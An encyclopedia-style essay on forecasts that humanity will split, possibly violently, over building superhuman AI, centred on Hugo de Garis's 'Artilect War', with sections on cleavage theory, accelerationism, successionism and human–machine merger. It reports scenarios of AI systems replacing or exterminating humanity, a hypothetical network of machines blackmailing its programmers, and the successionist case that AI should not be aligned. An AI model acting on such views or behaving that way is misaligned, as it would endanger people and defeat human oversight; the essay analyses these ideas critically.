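# Forecasts of political conflict between supporters and opponents of advanced AI

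## What these forecasts predict

Since 1989, a few writers have predicted that humanity will divide over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people, and some of them expect the division to end in war. The best-known forecast is by Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian AI researcher, who called this war the Artilect War. Other writers expect the division but no war, or expect people to divide along a different line.

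These forecasts predict a war between people over advanced AI. The more familiar prediction that machines will turn on their makers is separate, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other. Someone who thinks advanced AI would be perfectly obedient can still expect a war over it, because other people may not share that confidence. It is also possible to expect AI systems to seize power without a war between people, perhaps because nobody will see the danger in time. Machines could well serve as weapons in such a war, but humans on both sides would decide to start it.

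### Butler's machinists and anti-machinists

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) described such a war more than a century before de Garis, setting it some centuries in the past of an imaginary country. The chapters on machines grew out of his article "Darwin among the Machines", which a Christchurch newspaper printed in June 1863. In the novel, a professor writes a book arguing that machines are developing much faster than animals or plants ever did and will end by supplanting the human race. He fears the speed of change rather than any existing machine, and wants people to stop it "while we can still check it". He persuades the country, and the Erewhonians forbid all further invention and scrap every kind of machine less than 271 years old, a figure they reach by haggling. Misery follows, then a reaction that very nearly succeeds, and many years of civil war between parties called the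 machinists and the anti-machinists. The anti-machinists win and wipe out every trace of opposition. Butler's narrator reports, from hearsay, that half the population died.

*Erewhon* is satire, so it is evidence only that the idea of a war over machines is old. But it does illustrate that the side that wants to stop technology has a strong reason to use it until it has won. Butler's anti-machinists fight with every improvement in weaponry they can get, and people invent several new weapons during the war.

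### From disagreement to war

Butler takes his Erewhonians from an argument in a book to a law, and from there to armies, in very few sentences. Forecasts about AI can move just as quickly, and it helps to slow them down. There are four claims here, and a forecaster may make some of them without the rest:

1. Disagreement: people will hold opposed views about whether anyone should build superhuman AI.
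2. Organised politics: the disagreement will shape parties, campaigns and votes, and people will put money and careers into it.
3. Violence: some people will attack other people or property because of it.
4. War: organised armed forces will fight over it, either inside one country, as in *Erewhon*, or between states.

Each kind of conflict requires different evidence. Opinion surveys can show whether people disagree, and election results and campaign spending can show whether politics has organised around that disagreement. Police and court records document violence. No war over AI has happened yet, so the evidence on war has to come from research on how other wars began.

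Widespread disagreement about an issue does not always become a contest between parties. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, are an example. In *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*, Mathis (2026) reported in July that the backlash against them did not follow party lines neatly, and that Democrats and Republicans were each divided among themselves. The parties may eventually take opposite sides on such an issue, or they may stay divided internally, which usually makes it harder for either to build a platform on it. Democrats who won in the November elections had promised restrictions, but *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (The Week, 2026) noted that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had come out for a nationwide moratorium on data centres.

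Each of the four claims mostly builds on the one before it, except that violence can occur without organised politics. A lone arsonist can act while most of the public agrees and no party has taken a position. An attack on an AI researcher is therefore weak evidence that AI has reorganised politics, and weaker evidence that anyone will raise an army.

War is different, because it needs all the others: two sides that disagree, organisations that can recruit and command fighters, and of course violence. Its probability is therefore the product of a chain. Take some numbers invented purely for the arithmetic. A forecaster gives 90% to serious disagreement, 70% to organised politics if people disagree, 50% to violence if both of those happen, and 10% to war if all three do. Then

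0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03.

This forecaster can consistently put the chance of an organised and sometimes violent conflict over AI at nearly one in three (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32) and the chance of war at only 3%. If the last figure were 80% instead of 10%, the chance of war would rise to about 25%. Two people can agree about the polls, elections and attacks observed so far and still be this far apart, because they disagree about a step that nobody has yet observed. For the same reason, a forecaster who turns out to be right about the first three claims deserves some credit, but has not shown that the fourth is likely.

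### When a disagreement becomes a cleavage

Organised political conflict varies in strength. An issue can dominate one election and be gone by the next, or it can divide people for generations, so that they inherit their side from their parents. Political scientists call a lasting division of this kind a cleavage.

The idea goes back to Lipset and Rokkan's *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), which argued that Western political parties of the 1960s still reflected much older upheavals. *Cleavage Theory* (Marks et al., 2021) lists the three they meant: the building of national states across Europe, the emergence of Protestantism in the north, and the industrial revolution. Each changed how people lived and worked, and left groups with opposing interests.

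Lipset and Rokkan were rather vague about what exactly counted as a cleavage. Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair supplied a stricter definition in 1990, which Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, set out. It has three parts:

- a social group, meaning people who share a position in society;
- an identity, meaning values and beliefs that tell those people who they are;
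- organisations, such as unions or churches, that carry on the conflict.

Class is a clear example. Industry created a large population of wage earners who lived and worked in similar conditions. Many of them came to think of themselves as working class, and they built trade unions and labour parties. Bartolini and Mair thought that social position, group identity and political organisation strengthen one another over time and tend to develop in that order. Social position provides the conditions for a group identity, and the division becomes fully political only later, particularly as mass democracy develops.

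This is a demanding test for a dispute about AI. Campaign groups and donors can supply organisation within a year. A cleavage would also need a recognisable social group on each side, defined by occupation, education or religion, for example, whose members felt that being for or against AI was part of who they were. Some political scientists think ambitious politicians do more to create divisions than the older theory allowed, in which case the organisations might come first and the identities afterwards. But if those groups and identities never form, the dispute is a lobbying fight that could end when its funding runs out.

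The test does not require the members of each camp to agree with one another. Lipset and Rokkan observed that most Western parties with hopes of a majority are collections of groups that differ on a wide range of issues but are "still united in their greater hostility to their competitors". A camp against AI made up of trade unionists, clergy, people who live near data centres and people who fear human extinction would not be much odder than existing parties.

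A cleavage does not have to lead to bloodshed either. The division between workers and owners played out through strikes and elections in Sweden, but led to a civil war in Finland in 1918. A forecaster who showed that AI had become a true cleavage would therefore still have to argue for the last two claims.

### Two ways of being for AI

The issues the two sides would fight over are separate from how deeply they would be divided. "For AI" covers at least two largely unrelated positions, and readers can easily mistake reports of one for evidence of the other.

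Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is its plainest example. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes him as believing that AI as capable as people is possible and will bring a golden age of abundance, and that the danger is regulators stifling it. He has compared slowing AI down to murder. By 2026 this view had become a funded political programme. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups contesting AI policy in the United States, Gage (2026) puts Andreessen in a faction she calls the Tech Right, which holds that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws. This kind of accelerationism is meant to benefit human beings and does not require wanting them replaced.

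Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. According to Vox's newsletter *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), successionists believe AI systems could become morally better than people. They therefore think it would be wrong to hold these systems down or even to align them with human values, and that humanity should hand the world over to them even if humans go extinct as a result. A symposium called "Worthy Successor" is a plain example of successionism. Staff of several large AI companies attended, though they did not necessarily agree with the view.

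Critics sometimes define successionism more broadly. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* counts as successionist any ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as some combination of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". But someone who calls this outcome inevitable may dread it, whereas a successionist in the narrower sense welcomes it or is willing to accept it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* agrees with its argument against maximising some formal measure of intelligence or complexity, but points out that successionism need not involve maximising anything. Replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, would also qualify.

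Someone may want AI quickly because they want it to take over, but others may want it quickly without wanting a takeover. An accelerationist in the second group might quickly change sides if they believed that AI would really replace humanity. So when a forecast includes a camp that knowingly accepts the risk of human extinction, the size of that camp can't be estimated by counting the people who want faster AI.

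The same care applies to opponents, because a voter can support tighter rules for data centres without having any opinion about superhuman machines. After the 2026 elections, for example, Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on new data centres and wanted developers to pay their full electricity costs, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026).

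### Why the question is now practical

International Business Times reported that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll combined AI with data centres and measured how much the subject mattered to voters rather than which side they took, but it shows that concern with the subject is no longer confined to futurists. By Gage's count, super PACs focused on AI (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) had spent $72.3 million, more of it to restrain the industry than to speed it up. There have also been attacks on people linked to AI.

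Serious writers have defended four predictions about where the conflict will lead. De Garis predicts a war that kills billions, between people who want to build artilects, his word for machines vastly more intelligent than any human, and people who want to stop them. Other writers expect humanity to split over such machines without going to war. Others predict that attitudes to technology will replace left and right as the main division in politics. Some expect the conflict to be about the AI systems themselves, between people who think the systems deserve moral consideration for their own sake and people who think they are only machines.

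## The Artilect War: de Garis's forecast

Hugo de Garis spent much of his career trying to build early versions of the machines he warned about. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied mathematics and theoretical physics, moved into AI research at 40, and worked for eight years in Japan on an artificial brain. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, mentions that the Guinness Book of World Records listed de Garis's hardware as the world's largest artificial brain, and that a colleague wanted to know whether he was "truly insane or not".

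De Garis developed the forecast over about twenty years. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in May 1989, predicted that the main question of world politics would become whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), from that summer, called for a world conference on the subject. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) expanded the idea into a book-length draft, and the finished book came out in 2005. A 2008 conference paper by de Garis, also titled *The Artilect War*, condensed the argument to a few pages.

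### How the forecast changed

The 1989 essay defines an artilect more narrowly than the word suggests. De Garis accepted that people would build intelligent machines that stayed completely obedient, but he did not count these as artilects. An artilect redesigns itself by making random changes to its own structure and keeping whatever works. Nobody could know whether such a machine would stay friendly to people, because its "moral circuits" might change along with everything else. The choice between building artilects and not building them therefore leaves out the option of building very capable machines that remain under control, which many AI researchers would prefer. De Garis thought that option naive for anything truly superhuman, and much of his forecast depends on his being right, or at least on most people coming to agree with him.

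The table compares the three versions.

| | De Garis, written 1989 | De Garis, 2001 draft | De Garis, 2008 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camps | Cosmists and "Terras" | Cosmists and Terrans, with Cyborgs mostly counted as Cosmists | Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs |
| World government | Could enforce a ban or moratorium | Unlikely before 2050, so the United Nations attempts a ban | Probably exists by mid-century, and the Terrans seize it |
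| How the fighting starts | Not described | Terrans discover a secret Cosmist colony in space | Terrans stage a coup and a purge |
| Deaths | No figure | Billions | Billions |

In 1989, de Garis presented world government as a way to prevent the conflict. He doubted that a full world state would exist in time to enforce a ban, but he thought the artilect question was reason enough to set up a "skeleton" one within a generation. But he did not expect a moratorium to settle anything. He asked whether it should last forever, and suggested that humanity might have a moral duty to start the next phase of evolution. By 2008, he instead presented world government as something for one side to capture.

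De Garis added the Cyborgs gradually. Readers of his early essays wrote that he had missed people who would want to merge with the machines. In the 2001 draft he replied that he had considered a third camp and decided against it, partly to keep the story simple. He also thought the distinction would stop mattering, since a human brain with enough machinery attached is nearly all machine. By 2008 he had given the Cyborgs their own arguments and political party, but the war was still between the other two camps.

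In 1989 de Garis used the word "Cosmist" to refer to where the machines would go, because he expected them to leave Earth for the wider cosmos, but in the later texts it refers to how their supporters think. The programmer Hal Finney found the names confusing when he read an interview with de Garis in *Wired*. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) also noticed that the idea of Cosmists escaping from a Terran Earth resembled an earlier scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

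### The calculation behind the artilect

De Garis's confidence that the question will arise this century comes from a piece of arithmetic. He estimates how fast the brain processes information, estimates how fast matter could process it in principle, and compares the two. In the 2008 version de Garis takes a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, gives each neuron 10⁴ connections, and lets each connection signal at most about 10 bits a second:

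10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

For the machine, he imagines an object that fits in the hand and stores one bit on each of its atoms. Such an object has roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, which is a quadrillionth of a second, it can switch 10¹⁵ times a second:

10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits per second.

He rounds this up to 10⁴⁰, which makes the hand-held artilect 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times faster than a brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times faster than a brain. In the 2001 draft, de Garis had put the asteroid at 10⁵⁵ or 10⁶⁵, so his estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand. This matters less than it seems, because even if the hand-held figure were 10²⁰ times too high, the machine would still be ten thousand times faster than a brain.

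De Garis used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, to argue that artilects could be built. If the trend continued, storage would reach one bit per atom by about 2020. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, made the same point by comparing chips, which double their performance every year or so, with human brains, which took a million years to double their capacities. The 2020 date has passed, and the memory chips on sale today still use far more than one atom per bit.

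Heat is the other obstacle, and the 2001 draft explains at length how he hoped to get around it. Ordinary computers destroy information as they work. For example, an AND gate, a basic part of a circuit, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, so the gate has destroyed information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that destroying information produces heat. Circuits packed at the scale of molecules would get hot enough to explode.

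Reversible computers avoid this by using gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. The machine runs forwards to an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state, so it erases almost no information. De Garis concluded that engineers could then stack circuits in three dimensions with no limit on size, and this is how he scales up from a handheld object to a computer the size of an asteroid. Reversible computing is sound physics, but in the designs engineers have studied, the heat falls as the machine slows down, so it is optimistic to assume both femtosecond switching and no heat.

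### Why speed is not intelligence

The calculation counts only switching, and a machine can switch very fast without doing anything intelligent. A computer that runs a bad chess program a trillion times faster still plays bad chess, unless someone finds a way to turn the extra speed into better moves. The best evidence for this objection comes from de Garis, who observed in 2008 that the top supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits per second but were "far from being intelligent by human standards".

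His colleagues had raised the same objection earlier, and he replied to it in the 2001 draft. He argued that human beings are intelligent and conscious, and nature builds them by arranging molecules, so some arrangement of matter must produce intelligence. If scientists can't find another way, they can copy nature's. De Garis expected molecule-sized robots to map the brain's circuits, and brain builders to put each discovery straight into their machines. In time this would produce an "intelligence theory" that explained why Einstein was cleverer than most people, and engineers could then push whatever made the difference well beyond the human range.

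This reply does show that if brains are physical, machines with human-level intelligence are possible in principle, and it would be odd if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit. But the human brain is no evidence about minds a trillion trillion times better, or about how long they would take to build. The plan to extend a graph of human ability assumes that the trend will continue.

De Garis has a better argument that uses much smaller numbers. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons, so a machine no more intelligent than a person but a million times faster could do four years of doctoral work in about 30 seconds. This argument requires only one human-level design that runs fast, not a theory of superhuman intelligence.

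A war over artilects requires machines that look likely to outclass people, and large numbers of people who believe that they will. It does not depend on the 10⁴⁰ figure, so the political forecast may survive even if that calculation is wrong by thirty orders of magnitude. But the forecast fails if the public never finds the prospect believable or never finds it alarming, even if the physics is right.

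### What the Cosmists would say

De Garis lists his arguments for building artilects roughly in order of strength, starting with what he calls the big picture. Human beings live about 80 years, on one planet of one star among 200 billion in the galaxy, and their concerns look petty on that scale. Artilects could live indefinitely, travel, and understand the universe in ways that people can't. In the 2001 draft, de Garis imagines a visitor who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that nothing more complex can ever evolve, leaving the planet without plants, animals, or Beethoven. He grants that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", but thinks that if preventing it would have been a tragedy, refusing to build artilects would be one too.

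The story is effective, but the argument has a gap. If humans don't matter because the universe is indifferent to them, artilects don't matter either, since the universe is just as indifferent to them. A Cosmist has to add that greater intelligence is worth more in itself. De Garis adds this, and his Cosmists count one artilect as "worth" a trillion trillion people, but he gives no argument for that ratio. Someone who values human lives for reasons unrelated to processing speed can accept all of the astronomy and still be a Terran.

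Other arguments concern motivation. De Garis regards traditional religions as superstition but feels the impulse behind them, and he expects many scientists to feel the same. Building artilects would give them something godlike to serve that does not contradict what they know and that they could create themselves. He adds that people are naturally curious and will want to build artilects once they can, particularly if they have become rich and rather bored. He thinks the religious argument may be one of the Cosmists' strongest. It matters to his forecast of war because people have died for a faith much more often than for an industrial policy.

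De Garis calls economic and military momentum passive arguments, since they would operate whether or not anyone believed in Cosmism. He expected people to buy conversational computers that learned their owners' interests and kept them company, robots that cleaned the house, and machines that taught students at their own pace. Once these industries supported millions of jobs, they would be very hard to stop. The men who ran them would have money and pride invested in carrying on, and would make their products "warm and fuzzy" to calm the public.

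De Garis expected military research to be even harder to stop than commercial research, because the United States and China would become rivals and neither could let the other build more intelligent weapons. Public protest might slow commercial research, but governments would respond by moving military research into greater secrecy. As alarmed researchers resigned, the committed ones who stayed would make the weapons laboratories steadily more Cosmist. This part of the forecast depends on very few committed Cosmists, because companies and defence ministries could act as Cosmists would want for ordinary reasons of profit and security.

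### What the Terrans and Cyborgs would say

The main Terran argument is self-defence. If artilects might exterminate humanity, stopping the people who build them resembles shooting a burglar who has started killing your family. Cosmists would ask how small the risk must be before it is acceptable. In de Garis's 2001 draft, the Terrans reply that nobody can calculate the risk, and that the only way to be sure it is zero is never to build the machines.

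Opponents of artilects would say that nobody can calculate the danger because of how de Garis thinks engineers must build them. A brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, far too many to design one by one. Engineers would have to evolve the circuits by changing them at random, testing the results, and copying the best. This method produces circuits that work without anyone understanding why. Factory tests would not help much, since a machine of human intelligence or above might be dangerous during the test. AI companies today mostly use a different method, adjusting the connections in small calculated steps, but the worry still applies reasonably well because their engineers also do not write the behaviour by hand and struggle to explain it afterwards.

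A society that demanded zero risk in everything would do almost nothing. But the Terrans have another argument, which holds for any risk large enough to worry about. They say that Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of people who had never agreed to the gamble. De Garis calls this the argument from Cosmist "inconsideration". Building on a distant planet would not answer this objection, because the artilects could come back.

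The Terrans would also have a less rational fear of anything too different from themselves. De Garis thinks this fear would matter politically even if it were unfounded, because billions of people would share it. He imagines a mother who has computing matter the size of a grain of sugar added to her baby's brain. The child would look the same, but nearly all of its thinking would take place in the grain, and Terrans would see the child as an artilect in disguise.

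In the 2008 paper, de Garis gives the Cyborgs two arguments. They would rather become gods than watch other people build them, and they think that if everyone converted, nobody would be left to fight. He rejects the second argument because everyone would have to convert at the same pace. In 2001 he had also doubted that a person would still exist after converting, since the artilect's thoughts would swamp the original ones. The Cyborgs would also make the political conflict worse, because Terrans could not easily tell them from ordinary people, and the growing number of Cyborgs in daily life would make the threat feel close.

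The Terrans therefore conclude that it is better to kill a few million Cosmists than to lose billions of human beings. But de Garis also predicts that the resulting war will kill billions. A Terran who believed the whole forecast would face a much harder choice than the one de Garis usually describes, between the near-certain deaths of billions and a risk of unknown size that everyone dies. Some would still choose war, because extinction would be permanent, and de Garis himself says that humanity has a better chance of surviving a human war than a decision by artilects to wipe it out.

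### From household robots to war

The 2008 paper forecasts an escalation that begins in the laboratory, where molecule-sized tools reveal how the brain works and engineers copy what they learn. Robots and artificial brains become useful at home, and making them becomes the largest industry in the world. Owners notice that each year's models are cleverer than the last. Until then only specialists have argued about species dominance, but the general public starts to ask how clever the machines will get and whether anyone can stop them.

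Political parties then form around the three positions, and their language becomes less polite. As the gap between robots and people narrows, alarm turns into panic. People assassinate the heads of the companies that build artificial brains, and burn and sabotage robot factories. De Garis expects these attacks to make the Cosmists more determined rather than frighten them off.

Meanwhile the Terrans have been preparing to act before the machines become too powerful to fight. They seize the world government in a coup and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs, planning to kill millions. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments, expect the attack, and have their own weapons and forces. They quickly fight back, and the war begins.

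The early steps are fairly ordinary politics, apart from the technology. Industries grow until they are hard to restrain, and new fears produce new parties. De Garis explains least how scattered assassinations would lead to a worldwide coup. He does not say who would command the coup, why armies with a stake in intelligent weapons would join it, or why the Terrans could not win elections instead.

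In the 2001 draft, the Terrans more or less win. De Garis expects most people to turn out Terran when the choice becomes real. The trigger is one or more accidents, such as a household machine poisoning its owners, soldier robots running out of control, or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. The public then demands a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations tries to impose one. Some countries hold out at first. Japan, for instance, might refuse because it would lose its robot industry to Korea or China. Other countries might respond with an embargo, further accidents would follow, and in time probably every government would adopt Terran policies.

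In de Garis's forecast, enforcement is difficult because a person can build an artilect in a basement. Governments therefore have to monitor basements, and democracies start to behave like police states. Universities dismiss known Cosmists, the authorities spy on them at home, and fanatics kill some of them. The survivors, who include some of the richest and smartest people on Earth, form a secret society.

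De Garis says that in the Cosmists' place he would leave the planet. A few hundred carefully chosen people would settle on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or perhaps a religious order, and work on artilects and weapons. The weapons would have to be small enough to hide, such as artificial plagues that attack the human brain. In his scenario, the Terrans eventually find out and threaten to destroy the colony, and the colony threatens Earth in return. If the standoff turns into war, billions die. If the Terrans win, a later generation of Cosmists tries again, and he expects the cycle to repeat until the Cosmists succeed.

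The 2008 version of the war requires a humanity divided deeply enough to fill two armies. In the 2001 version, one side has already won the argument almost everywhere, but a few hundred people can still threaten billions because technology has made mass killing easy. Evidence of a deeply divided public would therefore support the 2008 version but have little bearing on the 2001 version, which depends more on future weapons and on how well governments can enforce a ban.

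De Garis calls his asteroid story speculation and invites readers to invent something more realistic. He says the details don't matter much to him because many routes lead to the same war, but he doesn't show that most plausible routes do. He describes one at length in 2001 and another in 2008, and spends little time on routes that end in a treaty, a stalemate, or a ban that people resent but obey. His confidence also varies. In the 2001 draft, he calls the war almost certain in the first chapter and "not certain" in the last. In the 2008 paper, he says in the abstract that the war will kill billions, and a few pages later that the dispute may lead to war.

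### His dates, and the condition they depend on

In his 1989 essay, de Garis put the decision about artilects 20 to 50 years away, between 2009 and 2039. In the 2001 draft, he was more cautious about the technology and gave more detail about the politics. He expected intellectuals to begin a vigorous debate between 2000 and 2010. He expected an artificial-brain industry to be established by 2010 and thriving by 2020, and molecular engineering to be well developed by 2020 to 2030. Real success in building artificial brains would take at least 50 years, and war would come late in the 21st century, after his own death. The 2008 paper still places the war in the second half of the century.

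The forecast depends on machine intelligence advancing slowly, as one of de Garis's correspondents pointed out. If machines go from dull to overwhelming within a few years, people will have no time to form camps, let alone armies, and the artilects will settle the question themselves. De Garis conceded the point and said that this criticism made him think more than any other he received. He called the interval between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time", and wrote that if it is only a few years, there will be no artilect debate and no artilect war, except perhaps one between artilects and humans.

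De Garis believed that the climbing time would last decades, because the brain is so complicated, and that the public and governments would need only five or ten years to react. His war can therefore happen only while the machines are impressive enough to frighten people and still weak enough for people to stop. If AI passes very quickly from human level to far beyond it, the war is less likely than de Garis thought, however bitterly people disagree about AI in the meantime. Slow progress would lengthen the period in which war is possible but would not guarantee one, since people would also have longer to get used to the machines. De Garis himself expected the public to tire of warnings and learn to live with clever machines, at least until something went badly wrong.

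### The comparison with capitalism and communism

De Garis compares the dispute with the one over who should own capital, which in his view dominated the politics of the previous two centuries and divided the world into capitalists and communists. He had already made this comparison in the 1989 essay, and in the 2001 draft he adds that he expects species dominance to divide people even more bitterly, because human survival is at stake rather than property.

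The precedent supports part of what he predicts. Parties, revolutions and alliances of states did form around a question that began in the books of a few intellectuals, and civil wars and killing on an enormous scale followed. But the two superpowers never fought the all-out war that people feared, although each had weapons that could have destroyed the other. De Garis cites that balance of nuclear terror as a model for the standoff between Earth and the asteroid, but it could equally serve as an example of two hostile, heavily armed camps avoiding war with each other.

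The quarrel over capital also allowed compromises, because a country can tax private firms, nationalise the railways and leave shops in private hands. De Garis thinks the artilect question allows none, since people either build artilects or do not. Yet the ban in his scenario limits how intelligent machines may be, and people can bargain over that limit and its enforcement. He also admits that most people would have some sympathy with both sides, and that he draws the division in black and white "for dramatic effect".

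Class politics also rested on groups that people could recognise, such as factory workers and owners. Such groups are the first part of Bartolini and Mair's definition of a cleavage, and de Garis's forecast mostly lacks them. He expects people to choose sides according to their personalities, abilities and interests, and thinks the camps will probably not follow geography. He guesses that Cosmists will tend to be cleverer and better educated, and that the leaders of the industry will mostly join them. If so, education and jobs might eventually give each camp a social base. Without one, Cosmists and Terrans would have beliefs and organisations but would be scattered through the same families and offices, which would make it harder to raise an army from either camp. De Garis's answer is the American Civil War, in which brother fought brother, but the sides in that war were clearly divided by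 geography.

### Publicly Terran, privately Cosmist

For about ten years de Garis presented both camps' cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose. In the 2001 draft he describes himself as publicly Terran, because he is raising the alarm, and privately Cosmist, because he thinks never building artilects would be a cosmic tragedy. He admits that he picked the names to favour his own side. He also had nightmares in which artilects killed his descendants, and his second wife's mother had died at Auschwitz, so the prospect of mass killing was real to him.

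De Garis continued his research anyway, arguing that machines of near-human intelligence were decades away and that simpler ones would spare people dull and dangerous work. He thought humanity could decide about more advanced machines later. He reached no firm answer on whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die. His Cosmist side would go on, but the rest of him found the idea repulsive. Strangers told him that he deserved to be killed if he persisted, and he replied that they were among the first Terrans.

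This ambivalence probably made the forecast better, because de Garis could argue both sides with conviction. Few people who warn about a conflict explain so well why anyone would join the side they fear. But he was also a promoter. He had earlier campaigned in the European media for what he called men's liberation, which he considered good training in how to push an ideology. He wanted the book to start the debate it predicted, and he helped found a film company called Artilect Productions. His promotion doesn't make him wrong, but he worked hard to spread his vocabulary, so if people now use it, that is weak evidence that the division was inevitable.

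In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads the predictions of de Garis, Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and other writers on AI as a form of religious apocalypse. He argues that they carry over the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts: a divided and unsatisfying present, a coming decisive break in history, and a transformed world beyond it in which minds escape the limits of the body.

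De Garis's own writing supports this reading. He calls Cosmism a religion and artilects gods, and hopes to be the dream's "prophet". The book draft follows its chapter on the war with one on a new "artilect era". One important difference from the usual pattern is that nobody promises the faithful they will be saved, and the artilects may well exterminate the people who built them.

Geraci's reading can explain features of the forecast that the evidence does not. Apocalyptic stories tend to have two sides, a final battle and an ending that nobody can prevent. De Garis's forecast has all three, even though he says that most people have mixed feelings and has changed his account of what leads to the war while keeping the same outcome. Readers who know the pattern have good reason to be suspicious of those parts of the forecast.

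But where an idea comes from, or what it resembles, does not determine whether it is true. Warnings about nuclear war also describe human pride bringing a sudden end to the world, and the danger from nuclear weapons is real. De Garis's claims about machines, public fear and military rivalry are claims about this world, and they would be just as likely or unlikely if he had stated them in plainer language. The religious reading may even support one of them. If some people do come to see building superhuman AI as a sacred duty, they will be harder to bargain with than people who only want to make money from it.

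## Forecasts of a split without a war

De Garis wrote in 2001 that he could see "no way out" of a war that would kill billions. His essay appeared on a website belonging to Ray Kurzweil, who agrees with him about much of the technology but is far more optimistic about its consequences. Even if superhuman machines are coming and people argue bitterly about them, the dispute might not lead to a great war. People may merge with the machines until the two camps can't be told apart, the opponents may be too weak to fight, or the builders may leave Earth. De Garis considered all three possibilities and thought none would prevent the war.

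### Merging with the machines

A war needs two sides that can tell each other apart. If people gradually add machine intelligence to their own brains, there may never be a clear divide between ordinary humans on one side and the machines and their builders on the other. For example, a woman with a memory implant, whose father has an older model and whose son has a newer one, would be hard to place on either side.

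Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with their technology. In a question-and-answer text in *Writings by Ray Kurzweil*, he expects tiny intelligent robots to spread through people's bodies, brains and surroundings, lengthening their lives and greatly increasing their intelligence. He calls the result an "intimate merger" between people and the technology they created. Playboy's *The New Human* reports his prediction that no clear separation will remain between human bodies and machines. In a more recent talk, posted on *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page of updates on his work, he argues that this separation is already beginning to blur. He expects computers to shrink until they fit inside a blood cell, and thinks this is how people will complete the merger.

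Other writers imagine merger differently. According to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), Kurzweil and Moravec both expect people to copy their minds into machines and eventually do without physical bodies. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, instead expects all humans to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Either kind of merger would end the dispute only if nearly everyone took part.

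Kurzweil and de Garis both appeared in "Human v2.0", a BBC documentary from October 2006 that contrasted people who hoped to download their minds and live indefinitely with people who feared destruction by ultra-intelligent machines. De Garis later recommended it to his readers as a clash between Kurzweil's optimism and his own pessimism. Andrew Orlowski's *BBC abandons science* (2006), in The Register, complained that Kurzweil's claims went unchallenged. Orlowski thought de Garis was there only to give an appearance of balance, since he accepted the same predictions and merely called them bad.

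Orlowski's review is rude, but he is right that the disagreement between de Garis and Kurzweil was narrow. He quotes de Garis asking of the machines, "How will they treat us?" Kurzweil answers that there will be no separate "they". He says enhanced people would "appear like gods to us today", and de Garis gives his Cyborgs the same ambition. They roughly agree about what an enhanced person could do, but disagree about whether everyone else would still regard that person as one of their own.

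De Garis thinks they would not, and his main reason is a calculation. De Garis (2012), in *Humanity Won’t Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, applies his earlier assumptions, one bit per atom and 10¹⁵ switches a second, to a cubic millimetre of sand. A grain that size contains more than 10¹⁹ atoms, so it could process at least

10¹⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁴ bits per second.

This is 10¹⁸, or a quintillion, times his estimate for the human brain. On his figures, even a tiny addition of computing matter would far exceed the capacity of the brain it was added to. In his story of a baby whose brain contains a piece of computing matter the size of a grain of sugar, Terrans regard the child as an artilect in disguise for the same reason.

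But the figures also give an absurd result for very small devices. If each atom switches 10¹⁵ times a second, ten atoms match de Garis's estimate of a whole brain's processing speed, yet they store only ten bits, too few to hold a phone number. The sudden jump from person to artilect comes largely from counting only speed. A real implant would also need memory, power, and some way to exchange signals with slow living cells, and engineers would probably improve these over many years. Gradual merger is therefore more plausible than de Garis allows, at least in its early stages. His objection would be stronger if the hardware came close to the limits he describes.

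De Garis also suspects that optimists refuse to think about war because the prospect horrifies them. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether merger would work.

### Would everyone have to change at the same rate?

De Garis also answers that merger avoids a war only if everyone converts at the same rate. Earlier technologies suggest that they would not. American cities had electric light decades before most American farms did, and about a quarter of the world's people still did not use the internet in 2025. Brain implants would cost more than a phone and require surgery, so there is little reason to expect them to spread more evenly.

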